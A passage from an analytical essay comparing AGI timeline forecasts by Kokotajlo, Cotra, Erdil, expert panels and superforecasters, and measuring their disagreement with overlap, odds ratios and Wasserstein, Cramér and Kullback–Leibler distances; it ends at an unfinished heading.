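Even two forecasters with identical narrow curves might not agree, because they can reach the same dates for different reasons. By Cotra's account, in 2020 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put more weight than she did on the idea that language models plus a lot of tinkering would be enough for transformative AI, which pointed to earlier dates. He also put more weight on things being hard, annoying and slow, which pointed to later ones. The two differences roughly cancelled out, so his timelines were similar to hers. Their curves would have looked nearly the same, although they disagreed about how AI would be built and how long engineering takes. News that a language model had made some part of AI research easy would have affected their forecasts differently.

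Forecasters can also share most of their reasoning and end up with very different distributions. Kokotajlo and Cotra both estimated how much computing power it would take to train AGI, allowed for better algorithms reducing that amount, and asked when companies would have enough. Kokotajlo thought the requirement was a few factors of ten lower than Cotra did. Cotra expected more trouble making AI reliable and getting it to learn new skills from a few examples. One of them remarked that they agreed qualitatively and disagreed quantitatively, and the other accepted this.

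Habryka suggested that a threshold in their method could make Cotra and Kokotajlo look further apart on the graph than they really were. In 2023 AI companies could increase the computing power behind a new model very quickly, just by spending more money. Cotra expected training runs to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years, after which growth would slow because it would require new data centres and chip factories. If AGI requires slightly more computing power than the fast growth can supply, it may arrive many years later than if it requires slightly less. Cotra gave about a 25% chance that the remote-work milestone would arrive before the fast growth ended, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not.

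Erdil gave a 50% chance that, looking back in 30 years, he would say a model like theirs had captured all or most of what mattered. He had in mind a version by the researcher Tom Davidson, which adds the effect of AI speeding up its own development. Erdil said he would end up agreeing with Cotra about remote work if this kind of model was basically right. If it was wrong in important ways, his timelines became much longer, because he saw no other clear path to AGI.

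That is specific enough to test by combining two curves with equal weight: Cotra's curve from the three-forecaster model and a later lognormal curve, also with a spread of 1. For the combination to have Erdil's overall median of 40 years, the later curve needs a median of about 123 years. The table compares the combination with what Erdil said in the dialogue.

| Outcome | Combined curve | Erdil's own figure |
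|---|---|---|
| Arrival within 4 years | 6% | 6% (for AGI by 2027) |
| More than 75 years | 36% | 33% |
| More than 175 years | 18% | 20% |

The match is surprisingly good, since only the median went into the calculation. It suggests that Erdil's very wide curve came largely from doubt about whether the method could be trusted, though it doesn't prove that he thought in exactly this way. Cotra gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2027, and half of that is already more than Erdil's 6%, so he can't have agreed with her precisely about the next few years.

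In this reconstruction, Cotra's and Erdil's distributions overlap by 63%, and 50 of those 63 percentage points come from Cotra's own curve, which Erdil accepts conditionally. Kokotajlo's and Cotra's distributions overlap by a similar amount, 56%, but both forecasters trust the method and disagree about its inputs. Evidence about how much computing power AGI needs would help settle their disagreement, but Erdil would first want to know whether computing power is the right thing to measure.

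In his 2025 essay, Erdil made a similar argument from a different trend. He calculated that if the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its past exponential rate, it would reach the value of all the world's remote work in seven or eight years. A forecaster with short timelines could accept that calculation. Erdil's median was about 20 years because he expected the growth to slow, as internet companies' revenue growth did after the dotcom boom. He gave automation within ten years a 30% chance, mostly to account for the possibility that the growth would not slow.

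### What would change their minds

Asking two forecasters how they would react to the same news can help show whether they agree for the same reasons. Near the end of the dialogue, Kokotajlo wrote a short scenario leading to superintelligence in the third quarter of 2026, and all three participants gave their probability of AGI by 2027 at each stage. Kokotajlo later explained that the scenario was a thought experiment and that his median was about a year after the scenario's date.

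| Stage of the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it begins | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a better model than GPT-4, able to operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Later in 2024: the model becomes a popular general assistant | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Early 2025: a bigger model plays some new games decently on the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Later in 2025: AI keeps learning new skills and doubles AI researchers' productivity | 90% | 75% | 30% |
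| Early 2026: AI does basically all of its developer's research | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Converting the percentages to odds shows that the forecasters react in much the same way until the last row, even though the percentages look very different. Between the start and late 2025, Kokotajlo's odds of AGI by 2027 rise ninefold, from 1:1 to 9:1, while Cotra's rise twelvefold and Erdil's about sevenfold. They would have treated the same events as roughly equally strong evidence. Most of the gap between them in late 2025 was there before the scenario began.

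Cotra had noticed that a gap of that kind is hard to argue about. She gave Kokotajlo's scenario a 25% probability where he gave it 50%, and called the difference "one bit of evidence", meaning a factor of two. Going from 25% to 50% actually triples the odds, which is closer to 1.6 bits, but she is still right that a consideration of that size is easy to find and hard to confirm.

At the last stage, Erdil's odds rise more than fortyfold, while Kokotajlo's and Cotra's roughly double. Erdil explained that he would already consider an AI able to do basically all the work of running an AI company to be AGI. Cotra objected that the AI in the scenario might be doing only the research. Erdil said his probability would then be lower, and that he might not raise his estimate from the previous stage at all if the AI couldn't take over the company's other work. Kokotajlo and Cotra both thought it most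 plausible that AI would become superb at AI research while still learning unfamiliar things less well than people do. Erdil didn't expect that combination.

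## How far do forecasters differ on AGI by 2030, 2035 and 2050?

In the 2023 dialogue, Kokotajlo gave AGI by 2027 a 50% chance and Erdil gave it 6%, so their fixed-date gap for 2027 was 44 percentage points. The fixed-date gap is probably the most practical measure of disagreement, because someone with a deadline, such as a government drawing up a five-year plan, wants to know how likely AGI is by then. But the size of the gap depends on which date the question writer chooses.

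### How large can the gap get?

Take two forecasters with densities p(t) and q(t), and suppose the first expects the milestone earlier. Their gap at date d is the difference between their running totals:

gap(d) = ∫ (p − q) dt, over all dates up to d

Dates where p is higher than q add to the gap, and dates where q is higher reduce it. So the gap can't be larger than the sum of p − q over every date where p is higher, including any after d. That sum is the part of the area under p that lies outside q. The whole area under p is 1 and the part it shares with q is the overlap, which gives

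gap(d) ≤ 1 − overlap

The gap reaches this limit if the two densities cross only once, because the gap at the crossing date then includes all of the positive difference and none of the negative. Ruth's and Karl's densities cross only once if "never" counts as one last period after all the others. Ruth's is higher until the end of 2044 and lower from then on. Their gap on that date is 25 points, which is the limit for their overlap of 0.75.

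If the densities cross more than once, the gap can stay well below the limit. Suppose two forecasters both have a median of 13 years, but one has a spread of 0.5 on the log scale and the other has a spread of 1.5. Their densities overlap by only 52%, so the limit is 48 points, but the gap between their probabilities never exceeds 24 points. The less certain forecaster gives a 30% chance of AGI within six years, while the more certain one gives 6%. Both give a 50% chance within 13 years, so a survey about that date alone would show no disagreement.

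### Year by year in the three-forecaster model

The lognormal curves for Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil give a probability of AGI by any date. Each year in the table means November of that year, a whole number of years after the dialogue. The gaps are differences between unrounded figures.

| Arrival by late | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil | Kokotajlo–Erdil gap | Kokotajlo–Cotra gap | Cotra–Erdil gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
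| 2030 | 71% | 27% | 4% | 67 | 44 | 23 |
| 2035 | 86% | 47% | 11% | 75 | 40 | 35 |
| 2050 | 97% | 77% | 35% | 62 | 20 | 42 |
| 2100 | about 100% | 96% | 74% | 25 | 4 | 22 |

Kokotajlo's and Erdil's probabilities of AGI by a given date differ most in mid-2036, when their density curves cross and the gap reaches 75 percentage points. Their distributions overlap by 25%, so the gap could not be larger. It is less than a tenth of a point smaller in late 2035, so they disagree about "AGI by 2035" almost as much as they do about any date.

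Cotra's probability of AGI by 2030 is much closer to Erdil's than to Kokotajlo's, but her probability of AGI by 2050 is much closer to Kokotajlo's. Her largest gap with Kokotajlo is 44 percentage points, at the start of 2031, and her largest gap with Erdil is 43 points, in 2046.

Some of these modelled gaps are too large, because Erdil's real distribution was wider than the model's curve for him. A spread of 1.5 fits his 6% for 2027 and implies about 12% by 2030, 21% by 2035, 40% by 2050 and 67% by 2100. His largest gap with Kokotajlo would then shrink to about 65 points, still around 2035.

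### Points and odds

A rise from 1% to 6% makes an event six times as likely, while a rise from 50% to 55% makes it only a tenth more likely, yet both are rises of five percentage points. For many purposes, it is therefore better to compare forecasters' odds. If the probability of arrival is P, the odds are P/(1 − P). Dividing one forecaster's odds by another's gives the odds ratio, which is also how strong the evidence would have to be to move the second forecaster to the first one's probability.

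| Arrival by late | Kokotajlo–Erdil gap in points | Kokotajlo's probability divided by Erdil's | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 49 | 47 | 93 |
| 2030 | 67 | 18 | 58 |
| 2035 | 75 | 7.6 | 49 |
| 2050 | 62 | 2.8 | 65 |
| 2100 | 25 | 1.3 | 222 |

The gap between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's probabilities, in percentage points, is largest in the middle years, when Kokotajlo thinks the milestone will probably have arrived and Erdil thinks it probably won't have. The ratio of their odds is lowest at the same time. In mid-2036, Kokotajlo's odds are 7 to 1 in favour and Erdil's are 7 to 1 against, a ratio of 49. The ratio is higher at earlier dates because Erdil almost rules out arrival that early. It is also higher at late dates, because Kokotajlo is almost certain the milestone will have arrived by 2100, while Erdil still gives a 26% chance that it won't have.

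For near-term dates, then, the two forecasters look closer in percentage points than in odds. But the odds ratio is much more sensitive to the tails of the curves, which forecasters think about least. The two men's own figures for AGI by 2027 give an odds ratio of 16. The model's ratio for late 2027 is 93, almost six times too high, because its curve gives Erdil 1% instead of 6%. The same error has little effect on the gap in percentage points, which is 49 in the model and 44 in the dialogue.

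### If the milestone has not arrived by the end of 2026

The 2023 curves include probability for years that have now passed. Someone who still trusted a curve, and had learned only that the milestone hadn't arrived, would delete the lapsed years and scale up the rest:

new F(d) = (F(d) − F(2026)) / (1 − F(2026))

F(d) is the old probability that AGI arrives by date d. In the model, Kokotajlo's probability of AGI arriving by late 2026 was 39%, Cotra's was 7% and Erdil's was less than 1%, so Kokotajlo's figures change most.

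| Arrival by late | Kokotajlo, before and after | Cotra, before and after | Erdil, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 71% → 53% | 27% → 21% | 4% → 4% |
| 2035 | 86% → 78% | 47% → 43% | 11% → 11% |
| 2050 | 97% → 95% | 77% → 75% | 35% → 34% |

The gap for 2035 narrows from 75 percentage points to 67, and the largest gap is now 69 points, in mid-2039. The two forecasters are slightly closer because time has passed, though neither was persuaded by an argument.

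Real forecasters also take other news into account. Kokotajlo's updated curve would have a median of mid-2030, but in August 2026 his actual median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, if anything a harder milestone, was more than a year earlier. He evidently thought the other news since 2023 favoured early arrival.

### The expert panel in 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters (people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments). Its eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that "can outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation", measured against human performance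 in 2025. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each job, and running it may cost at most five times as much as the human labour. A footnote in the post describes the milestone as beating top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks, which sounds harder.

The panelists forecast AGI indirectly. They gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they expect this to happen if it does. The median expert put the probability at 80%. Assuming the panel does agree before 2100, the experts' forecasts gave a 25% chance of agreement by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% probability of agreement before 2100, but their median year was slightly earlier, at 2047.

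To compare these answers with forecasts that don't assume arrival, multiply them by 80%.

| Experts' forecast | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Rough overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| By 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The headline date of 2050 is therefore a conditional median. The overall probability doesn't reach 50% until around 2057, assuming it rises at a constant rate between the 2050 and 2065 figures.

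The multiplication is only approximate, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people. Suppose three panelists give 99%, 80% and 30% for arrival before 2100, and 90%, 20% and 50% for arrival by 2050 if it happens at all. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each panelist's own two answers gives 89%, 16% and 15% for arrival by 2050, with a median of 16%. The error disappears if the panelists rank in the same order on both questions. They probably do, roughly, since people who are confident that AGI will come also tend to expect it sooner, so 40% is a reasonable but rough estimate.

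The institute's dates don't include 2030 or 2035. A lognormal curve through its 2039 and 2050 dates gives about a 3% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 and 12% by the end of 2035. Both figures are extrapolations into the early tail, and I would trust the 2035 figure more.

Medians also don't show how far apart the panelists are. For a different survey, of AI researchers, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends showing this spread with a shaded band that contains the middle half of the individual cumulative curves. The band's height at any year is the gap between the probabilities given by the researcher a quarter of the way from the top and the one a quarter of the way from the bottom. The panel's eighth-wave highlights have no such band for AGI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), on the ninth wave, has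 no new AGI dates.

The panel's early figures may be too low. When the eighth wave opened, the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability took a skilled person 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted that this would rise to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which managed tasks of 3.1 hours. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. An error about the next year weakens a 3% forecast for 2030 quite a lot, though it doesn't settle what will happen by 2050.

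### The panel beside the short-timeline forecasters

At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's distribution implied a 76% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI by January 2037. The panel's rough figure is 20% by 2039, and its figure for the earlier date can't be higher, so the gap is at least 56 points.

The panel's milestone requires less ability than Kokotajlo's but adds other conditions. His system has to match the very best experts, while the panel's has to beat a professional at the 90th percentile, so on ability alone he should give the panel's milestone more than 76%. The panel's system must also be on sale at a limited price, and more than half of the panelists must agree that it qualifies. These conditions could delay the milestone, because a company might keep such a system for its own use or panelists might argue about it for years.

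I doubt that these extra conditions explain most of the gap. Kokotajlo's median at the time was December 2030. If the median panelist agreed with him about what AI will be able to do, they would have to expect the system to take more than 25 years to go on sale and convince the panel.

Metaculus forecasters are much closer to Kokotajlo than to the panel. Their median for AGI was 2033 in February 2026. In a later snapshot of about 1,900 forecasters, it was 8 November 2030, with a 25% chance by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036. Kokotajlo gives almost the same probability, 76%, for a date three months later. The milestones differ, so the match may be partly luck. Still, it is hard to dismiss the 76% as one unusual person's opinion when a large crowd gives nearly the same answer to a broadly similar question.

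A narrower milestone allows a fairer comparison. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from around 15%. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a "Superhuman AI Researcher" by the same date, a milestone reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The forecasts differ by a little over 20 points, or a factor of about two and a half in odds. Both come from AI safety researchers who follow much the same evidence, and the gap is well under half the gap between Kokotajlo and the panel.

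In the autumn, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded on 10 November with *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which replaced the August forecast. It forecasts that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development by much. All of the project's forecasters, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, now share that view. The panel answered its questions six months before METR's estimate, so its forecasts may differ from theirs partly because its information was older.

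### Older forecasts for the same years

Many of the fixed-date figures still cited come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about catastrophes and the technologies that might cause them, and tried to persuade one another. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out. One question was when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, also collected forecasts from other groups. The table adds Davidson's estimates, which are explained below.

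| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 1% | 20.5% | 75% |
| All tournament experts, 2022 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| Tournament domain experts, 2022 | 9% | 46% | 87% |
| Samotsvety forecasting group, January 2023 | 31% | 63% | 81% |
| Davidson, 2021 | 6% | 11% | 20% |

The domain experts and the superforecasters differ by 8 percentage points for 2030, 25.5 for 2050 and 12 for 2100. Their odds differ by factors of 9.8, 3.3 and 2.3, so their 2030 forecasts are the closest in percentage points but the furthest apart in odds. However, the figures for domain experts come from only five people, and those for all experts from at most 15.

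Good forecasters also disagree with each other. Samotsvety, a team with an exceptional forecasting record, gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, while the tournament's superforecasters gave 1%. Samotsvety was forecasting a system that could pass a demanding Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person, and made its forecast after ChatGPT's release. 80,000 Hours adds that the team's members had engaged much more deeply with AI, which gave them more knowledge but may also have selected for people who already thought AI was important.

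The tournament's forecasters were not very consistent across definitions either. In a survey afterwards, superforecasters gave a median of only 13% for AGI by 2070, lower than their tournament figure for 2050. The survey defined AGI as a system that is cheap and can fully replace human labour, or one that transforms the world as much as such a system would. This stricter definition may justify some of the difference, but the two figures give very different impressions of what superforecasters believed.

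Superforecasters' and experts' forecasts were closer together by 2026. In the tournament, experts gave AGI by 2050 more than twice the probability that superforecasters did. On the 2026 panel, superforecasters give AGI about a 40% chance by 2047, and experts give it about the same chance by 2050. This is weak evidence of convergence because the people and the definitions have changed, but superforecasters seem to account for most of the change in the forecasts.

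Davidson's row comes from a method that ignores almost everything about AI. In a report for Open Philanthropy, he asked what someone should have believed in 2021 about when AGI would arrive if they had been in isolation since 1956, when the field began, and had heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had yet built AGI. He defined AGI as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

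He started from Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2). With 64 years of failure by the end of 2020, the chance of AGI was 1/66 for 2021 and about 20% for the 16 years to the end of 2036. But Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out that the same rule would have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten.

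Davidson therefore looked at how long other ambitious technologies had taken, and settled on a chance of about 1 in 300 for the first year. The formula becomes 1/(n + 300), and the probability of AGI by 2036 falls to 4%. The probability is higher if each "try" is a fixed percentage increase in research effort or computing power instead of a calendar year, because both were growing fast. His central estimate of 8% by 2036 is a weighted average of these versions, with an initial 10% probability that AGI is impossible. Other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

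Davidson meant the 8% as a starting point for people to adjust with evidence about real AI systems, so it is a mistake to quote it as a rival to Kokotajlo's or Cotra's forecasts. His probability is 5 points above the tournament superforecasters' for 2030, but about 10 points below theirs for 2050 and 55 points below for 2100, so neither forecast is higher at every date.

### Below 1% by 2043

Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest is a rare case in which several people gave probabilities for the same event by the same date. The contest asked about AGI by 2043, meaning roughly AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. The judges' probabilities ranged from about 10% to about 45%. One entry, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), put the probability at 0.4%.

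The two authors broke the event into ten steps and estimated the chance of each one if the earlier steps succeed.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one worker | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Chip and power production grows enough | 46% |
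| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for example by warning people to slow down | 90% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is almost certain to give a low answer, but they say the steps are general enough to cover many routes to AGI. They also say they adjusted each estimate for the success of the earlier steps, raising some and lowering others. For example, they assume that a world on track for AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's world does, but would also face a higher risk of war and of regulation that halts progress.

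The reply is only partly convincing. Progress on one step can make another easier, which a list of separate hurdles tends to miss. Excellent algorithms would need fewer chips, and an AI that could do research might design the robots. The third step does combine uncertainty about software and hardware, but a forecaster who expects AI to speed up AI research would want much more allowance for such links throughout the list.

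Slightly higher estimates at every step would also make the product much larger. The ten estimates have a geometric mean of 58%, so ten steps at 58% each would give the same 0.4%. Ten steps at 79% each would give about 10%, the lowest judge's figure. At 92% each they would give about 45%, which is the highest judge's figure and roughly a hundred times the paper's.

The entry's probability is less than 10 percentage points below the lowest judge's, while the judges' probabilities span 35 points. In odds, however, the entry is further from the lowest judge than the judges are from each other. The least confident judge's odds are 28 times the entry's, and the most confident judge's odds are about 7 times the least confident judge's.

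Much of the difference comes from what the milestone requires. Even if capable AI that learned quickly and ran cheaply were certain, the authors' remaining estimates would give only a 10% chance of reaching their milestone by 2043, because the world might lack the robots, chips and power stations, or something might interrupt the work. They agree that AGI is likely eventually, and they expected "stunning advancements" within 20 years. A forecaster who expects AI to do remote work soon could accept all their doubts about robots and factories without changing that forecast.

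## Do other measures of distance give the same answer?

Suppose one forecaster is certain that AGI will arrive in 2030, another is certain of 2031 and a third is certain of 2090. Any two of their distributions have an overlap of 0, so overlap doesn't show that the first two forecasters nearly agree. Cumings-Menon, Shin and Sill (2021), in *Measuring Disagreement in Probabilistic and Density Forecasts*, therefore choose a measure that keeps growing as the dates move apart, even when the distributions don't overlap.

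Several measures other than overlap can be used to compare forecasts. For AGI timelines, they can give different answers about whether two forecasters are close, and even about whether a change in their forecasts has brought them closer.

### Three more measures

If you draw two forecasters' cumulative curves on the same axes, the area between the curves is the Wasserstein distance. The height of the graph is a probability and its width is in years, so the area is in years too. For cumulative curves F and G,

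Wasserstein distance = ∫ |F(t) − G(t)| dt

You can get the same number by comparing dates. Take the difference between the two forecasters' 1% dates, their 2% dates and so on up to 99%, and average the differences. (The exact version uses every percentage, not just whole ones.)

The Cramér distance squares the fixed-date gap at every date before adding up:

Cramér distance = ∫ (F(t) − G(t))² dt

Squaring gives small gaps very little weight. A year in which the forecasters differ by 50 percentage points adds 0.25 to the total, while a year in which they differ by 5 points adds 0.0025. If both forecasters are certain of their dates, the Cramér and Wasserstein distances both equal the number of years between those dates.

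The Cramér distance is closely tied to the continuous ranked probability score, a standard way to grade a forecast once the outcome is known. The score adds up the squared gaps between the forecaster's cumulative curve and one that jumps from 0 to 1 on the actual date, so lower is better. Before the outcome is known, each forecaster can work out how much worse the other's score should be than his own, on average, if his own distribution is right. This expected difference is the Cramér distance, and it is the same for both forecasters. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2026) recommends expected differences of this kind, for this and other scores, as measures of disagreement.

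Kullback–Leibler divergence is the equivalent for the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the density a forecaster gave to the actual date. If a forecaster has density p and a rival has density q, the advantage the forecaster expects is

D(p, q) = ∫ p(t) ln(p(t)/q(t)) dt

The advantage is measured in nats, and an advantage of one nat means the forecaster's density at the actual date is about 2.7 times the rival's. The two forecasters may expect different advantages, so D(p, q) and D(q, p) can differ.

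### Kokotajlo and Erdil again

In the three-forecaster model, each of Erdil's dates is ten times as far away as Kokotajlo's. Their 10% dates are 10 years apart, their medians 36 years and their 90% dates 130 years. The average over all percentages is 59 years. For two lognormal curves with medians m₁ and m₂ (the later one) and a common spread s, the formulas are short:

Wasserstein distance = (m₂ − m₁) × e^(s²/2)

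Kullback–Leibler divergence = (ln(m₂/m₁))² / 2s²

The table shows the effect of making both forecasters less certain by raising their spread from 1 to 2 while keeping their medians at 4 and 40 years. The last two rows cover only dates up to November 2100.

| Measure | Spread 1 | Spread 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between medians | 36 years | 36 years |
| Overlap | 25% | 56% |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 2.65 nats | 0.66 nats |
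| Wasserstein distance | 59 years | 266 years |
| Cramér distance | 22.7 years | 27.3 years |
| Wasserstein distance up to 2100 | 37 years | 28 years |
| Cramér distance up to 2100 | 20.3 years | 10.6 years |

Doubling the spread brings Kokotajlo and Erdil much closer by both overlap and Kullback–Leibler divergence. With a spread of 1, each expects his density at the actual date to be about 14 times the other's, on a geometric average, but with a spread of 2 that ratio falls to about 2.

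Yet their Wasserstein distance more than quadruples, because their 90% dates are now 467 years apart. Nearly two thirds of the 266 years comes from the period after 2500. That part depends on the lognormal curve's shape many centuries from now, and nobody has good grounds for choosing one shape over another.

If we treat all dates after 2100 as the same outcome, doubling the spread reduces the Wasserstein distance from 37 years to 28 and roughly halves the Cramér distance. So whether doubling the spread increases or decreases the distance depends on whether we distinguish between dates after 2100.

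A smaller change to the model causes the same problem. A spread of 1.5 fits Erdil's own statements better than 1. If only his spread changes, from 1 to 1.5, the Wasserstein distance between him and Kokotajlo rises from 59 years to 117. The distance up to 2100 is still 37 years, so the figure with the cut-off is much safer to quote.

With the wider curve for Erdil, the two men also no longer expect the same advantage on the logarithmic score. Kokotajlo expects to beat Erdil by 1.3 nats, while Erdil expects to beat Kokotajlo by 2.9. Erdil expects the larger margin because, if he is right, the milestone may well arrive on a date that Kokotajlo thought almost impossible, which the logarithmic score penalizes heavily. The milestone will probably arrive on a date to which Erdil gave at least some probability if Kokotajlo is right.

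Cotra's position between Kokotajlo and Erdil also depends on the measure. In the original model, her forecast overlaps almost equally with each of theirs, and the divergences are similar, at 0.69 nats from Kokotajlo and 0.63 from Erdil. But her Wasserstein distance is 15 years from Kokotajlo and 45 from Erdil. Her median wait is about three times Kokotajlo's, and Erdil's is about three times hers. Overlap and divergence depend on those ratios, while Wasserstein distance depends on the gaps in years, and tripling Cotra's wait adds many more years than tripling Kokotajlo's.

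Calculating the Wasserstein distance on the logarithm of the waiting time expresses the disagreement as a ratio. Between Kokotajlo and Erdil, that ratio is a factor of 10 if their distributions have the same spread, however wide it is.

### Later, or less sure?

A distance of 59 years could mean that one forecaster expects AGI later than the other, or that one is less sure when it will come. *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances* (Resin, Wolffram and colleagues, 2024) shows how to divide the distance into a part due to location and a part due to spread.

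For the Wasserstein distance, the method compares the forecasters' central intervals. The lower ends of Kokotajlo's and Erdil's 80% intervals are 10 years apart and the upper ends are 130 years apart, a total of 140. Moving Kokotajlo's whole interval 10 years later would remove 10 years of difference at each end, so 20 of the 140 years count as location. The other 120 count as spread because Erdil's interval is 120 years wider. If one interval lies inside the other, the whole difference counts as spread. The method repeats this calculation for every central interval, from the narrowest to the widest, then averages each part and halves it to get the final split.

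Location accounts for 19 of the 59 years of distance between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts, and spread accounts for the other 40. When the spread of both curves doubles, location's contribution falls to 12 years and spread's rises to 254, so the whole increase in distance comes from spread.

Spread contributes to the difference because Erdil's intervals are ten times as wide as Kokotajlo's in calendar years. The model gives both men the same spread on a logarithmic scale, so on that scale the entire difference would be location. The method also has no separate category for skewness, which is a drawback for AGI timelines because their long late tails add to the spread it measures.

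The method is most useful when two forecasters have the same median. The earlier pair both had medians of 13 years, with spreads of 0.5 and 1.5. Each of the surer forecaster's central intervals lies inside the other's, so the whole Wasserstein distance of 29 years is due to spread rather than location. That is about twice the distance between Kokotajlo and Cotra, whose medians are nine years apart.

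The Cramér distance between the two forecasters with equal medians is also entirely due to spread, but it is only 3.2 years, slightly less than the 3.5 years between Kokotajlo and Cotra. Resin and colleagues found the same insensitivity to spread when they compared 29 climate models with records of summer temperature extremes in Europe. Differences in spread made up a substantial part of the Wasserstein distance for some models but were mostly negligible in the Cramér distance. The Cramér distance is therefore an unreliable way to tell whether two forecasters are equally confident.

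### What economists learned by asking for both

Most AGI forecasters give a date without a distribution. Economists can check how much a single figure leaves out, because participants in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which began in 1968, give a single figure for growth or inflation and also assign probabilities to ranges such as "2% to 3%". The European Central Bank has run a similar survey since 1999. In *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations*, Manski (2017) argues that cautions about single-figure predictions apply to forecasts of any uncertain event, not only economic ones.

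On average, the single figures match the distributions well. *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction* (Zarnowitz and Lambros, 1983) compared 3,378 pairs of forecasts by 80 regular participants. In forecasts of growth in national output made at the end of the previous year, the single figures were too low by an average of 0.92 percentage points, and the means of the distributions by 0.98.

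Individual forecasters are less consistent. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2006), in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, examined 3,173 forecasts from 1992 to 2004. The survey doesn't specify whether the single figure should be a mean, a median or a mode, so they tested whether it could be any of these for the forecaster's own distribution. In the first quarter of the year, 25% of the figures for growth could not have been the median. The figures that could not be the median mostly made the economy look better than the distribution did, with 74% of those for growth too high and 78% of those for inflation too low.

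Forecasters who gave an optimistic figure in one survey were more likely to give one in the next. Two people can therefore keep giving different figures even if they have the same beliefs, or give the same figure even if their beliefs differ.

Rich and Tracy (2018), in *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement*, tested whether disagreement in single figures can substitute for disagreement in whole distributions. For each forecaster in the European survey, they calculated the average distance between that forecaster's single figure and everyone else's, and the average Wasserstein distance between their distribution and everyone else's. The first measure accounted for 63% to 76% of the variation in the second, depending on whether the forecast was for growth, inflation or unemployment. But in the half of the data with the least disagreement in single figures, it accounted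 for only 4% to 20%, compared with 62% to 80% in the other half.

If the same holds for AGI, headline dates are enough to show that Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree. They are a poor guide to disagreement when medians are close. In the 2026 expert panel, for example, the superforecasters' median year was 2047 and the experts' was 2050, but the two groups' distributions could be nearly identical or very different.

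Inflation forecasts provide a real example of similar central estimates with different levels of confidence. Cumings-Menon and colleagues used a version of the Wasserstein distance to divide disagreement in the European survey into differences between forecasters' means and differences between their standard deviations, which together explained nearly all of it. The means were closer together for inflation five years ahead than for inflation five or six quarters ahead, probably because the central bank aimed to keep inflation just below 2%. But the standard deviations were further apart at five years, which means forecasters disagreed about how likely the bank was to hit its target.

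Economists have also used the spread of single-number forecasts to estimate how unsure forecasters are, but this works badly. In the data Zarnowitz and Lambros studied, single-number forecasts of inflation at the shortest horizon had a standard deviation of 0.34 points, while the average forecaster's own distribution had a standard deviation of 0.76 points. Rich and Tracy found almost no useful relationship between how far a forecaster's single number was from other people's and how unsure that forecaster was.

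A single figure is probably less informative for AGI timelines than for economic forecasts. The economic distributions were close to symmetrical on average, so it made little difference whether a forecaster gave the mean, the median or the mode. AGI timelines are so skewed that the choice can move the date by years, as it did for Kokotajlo's forecast at the start of 2026.

### Which measure to use

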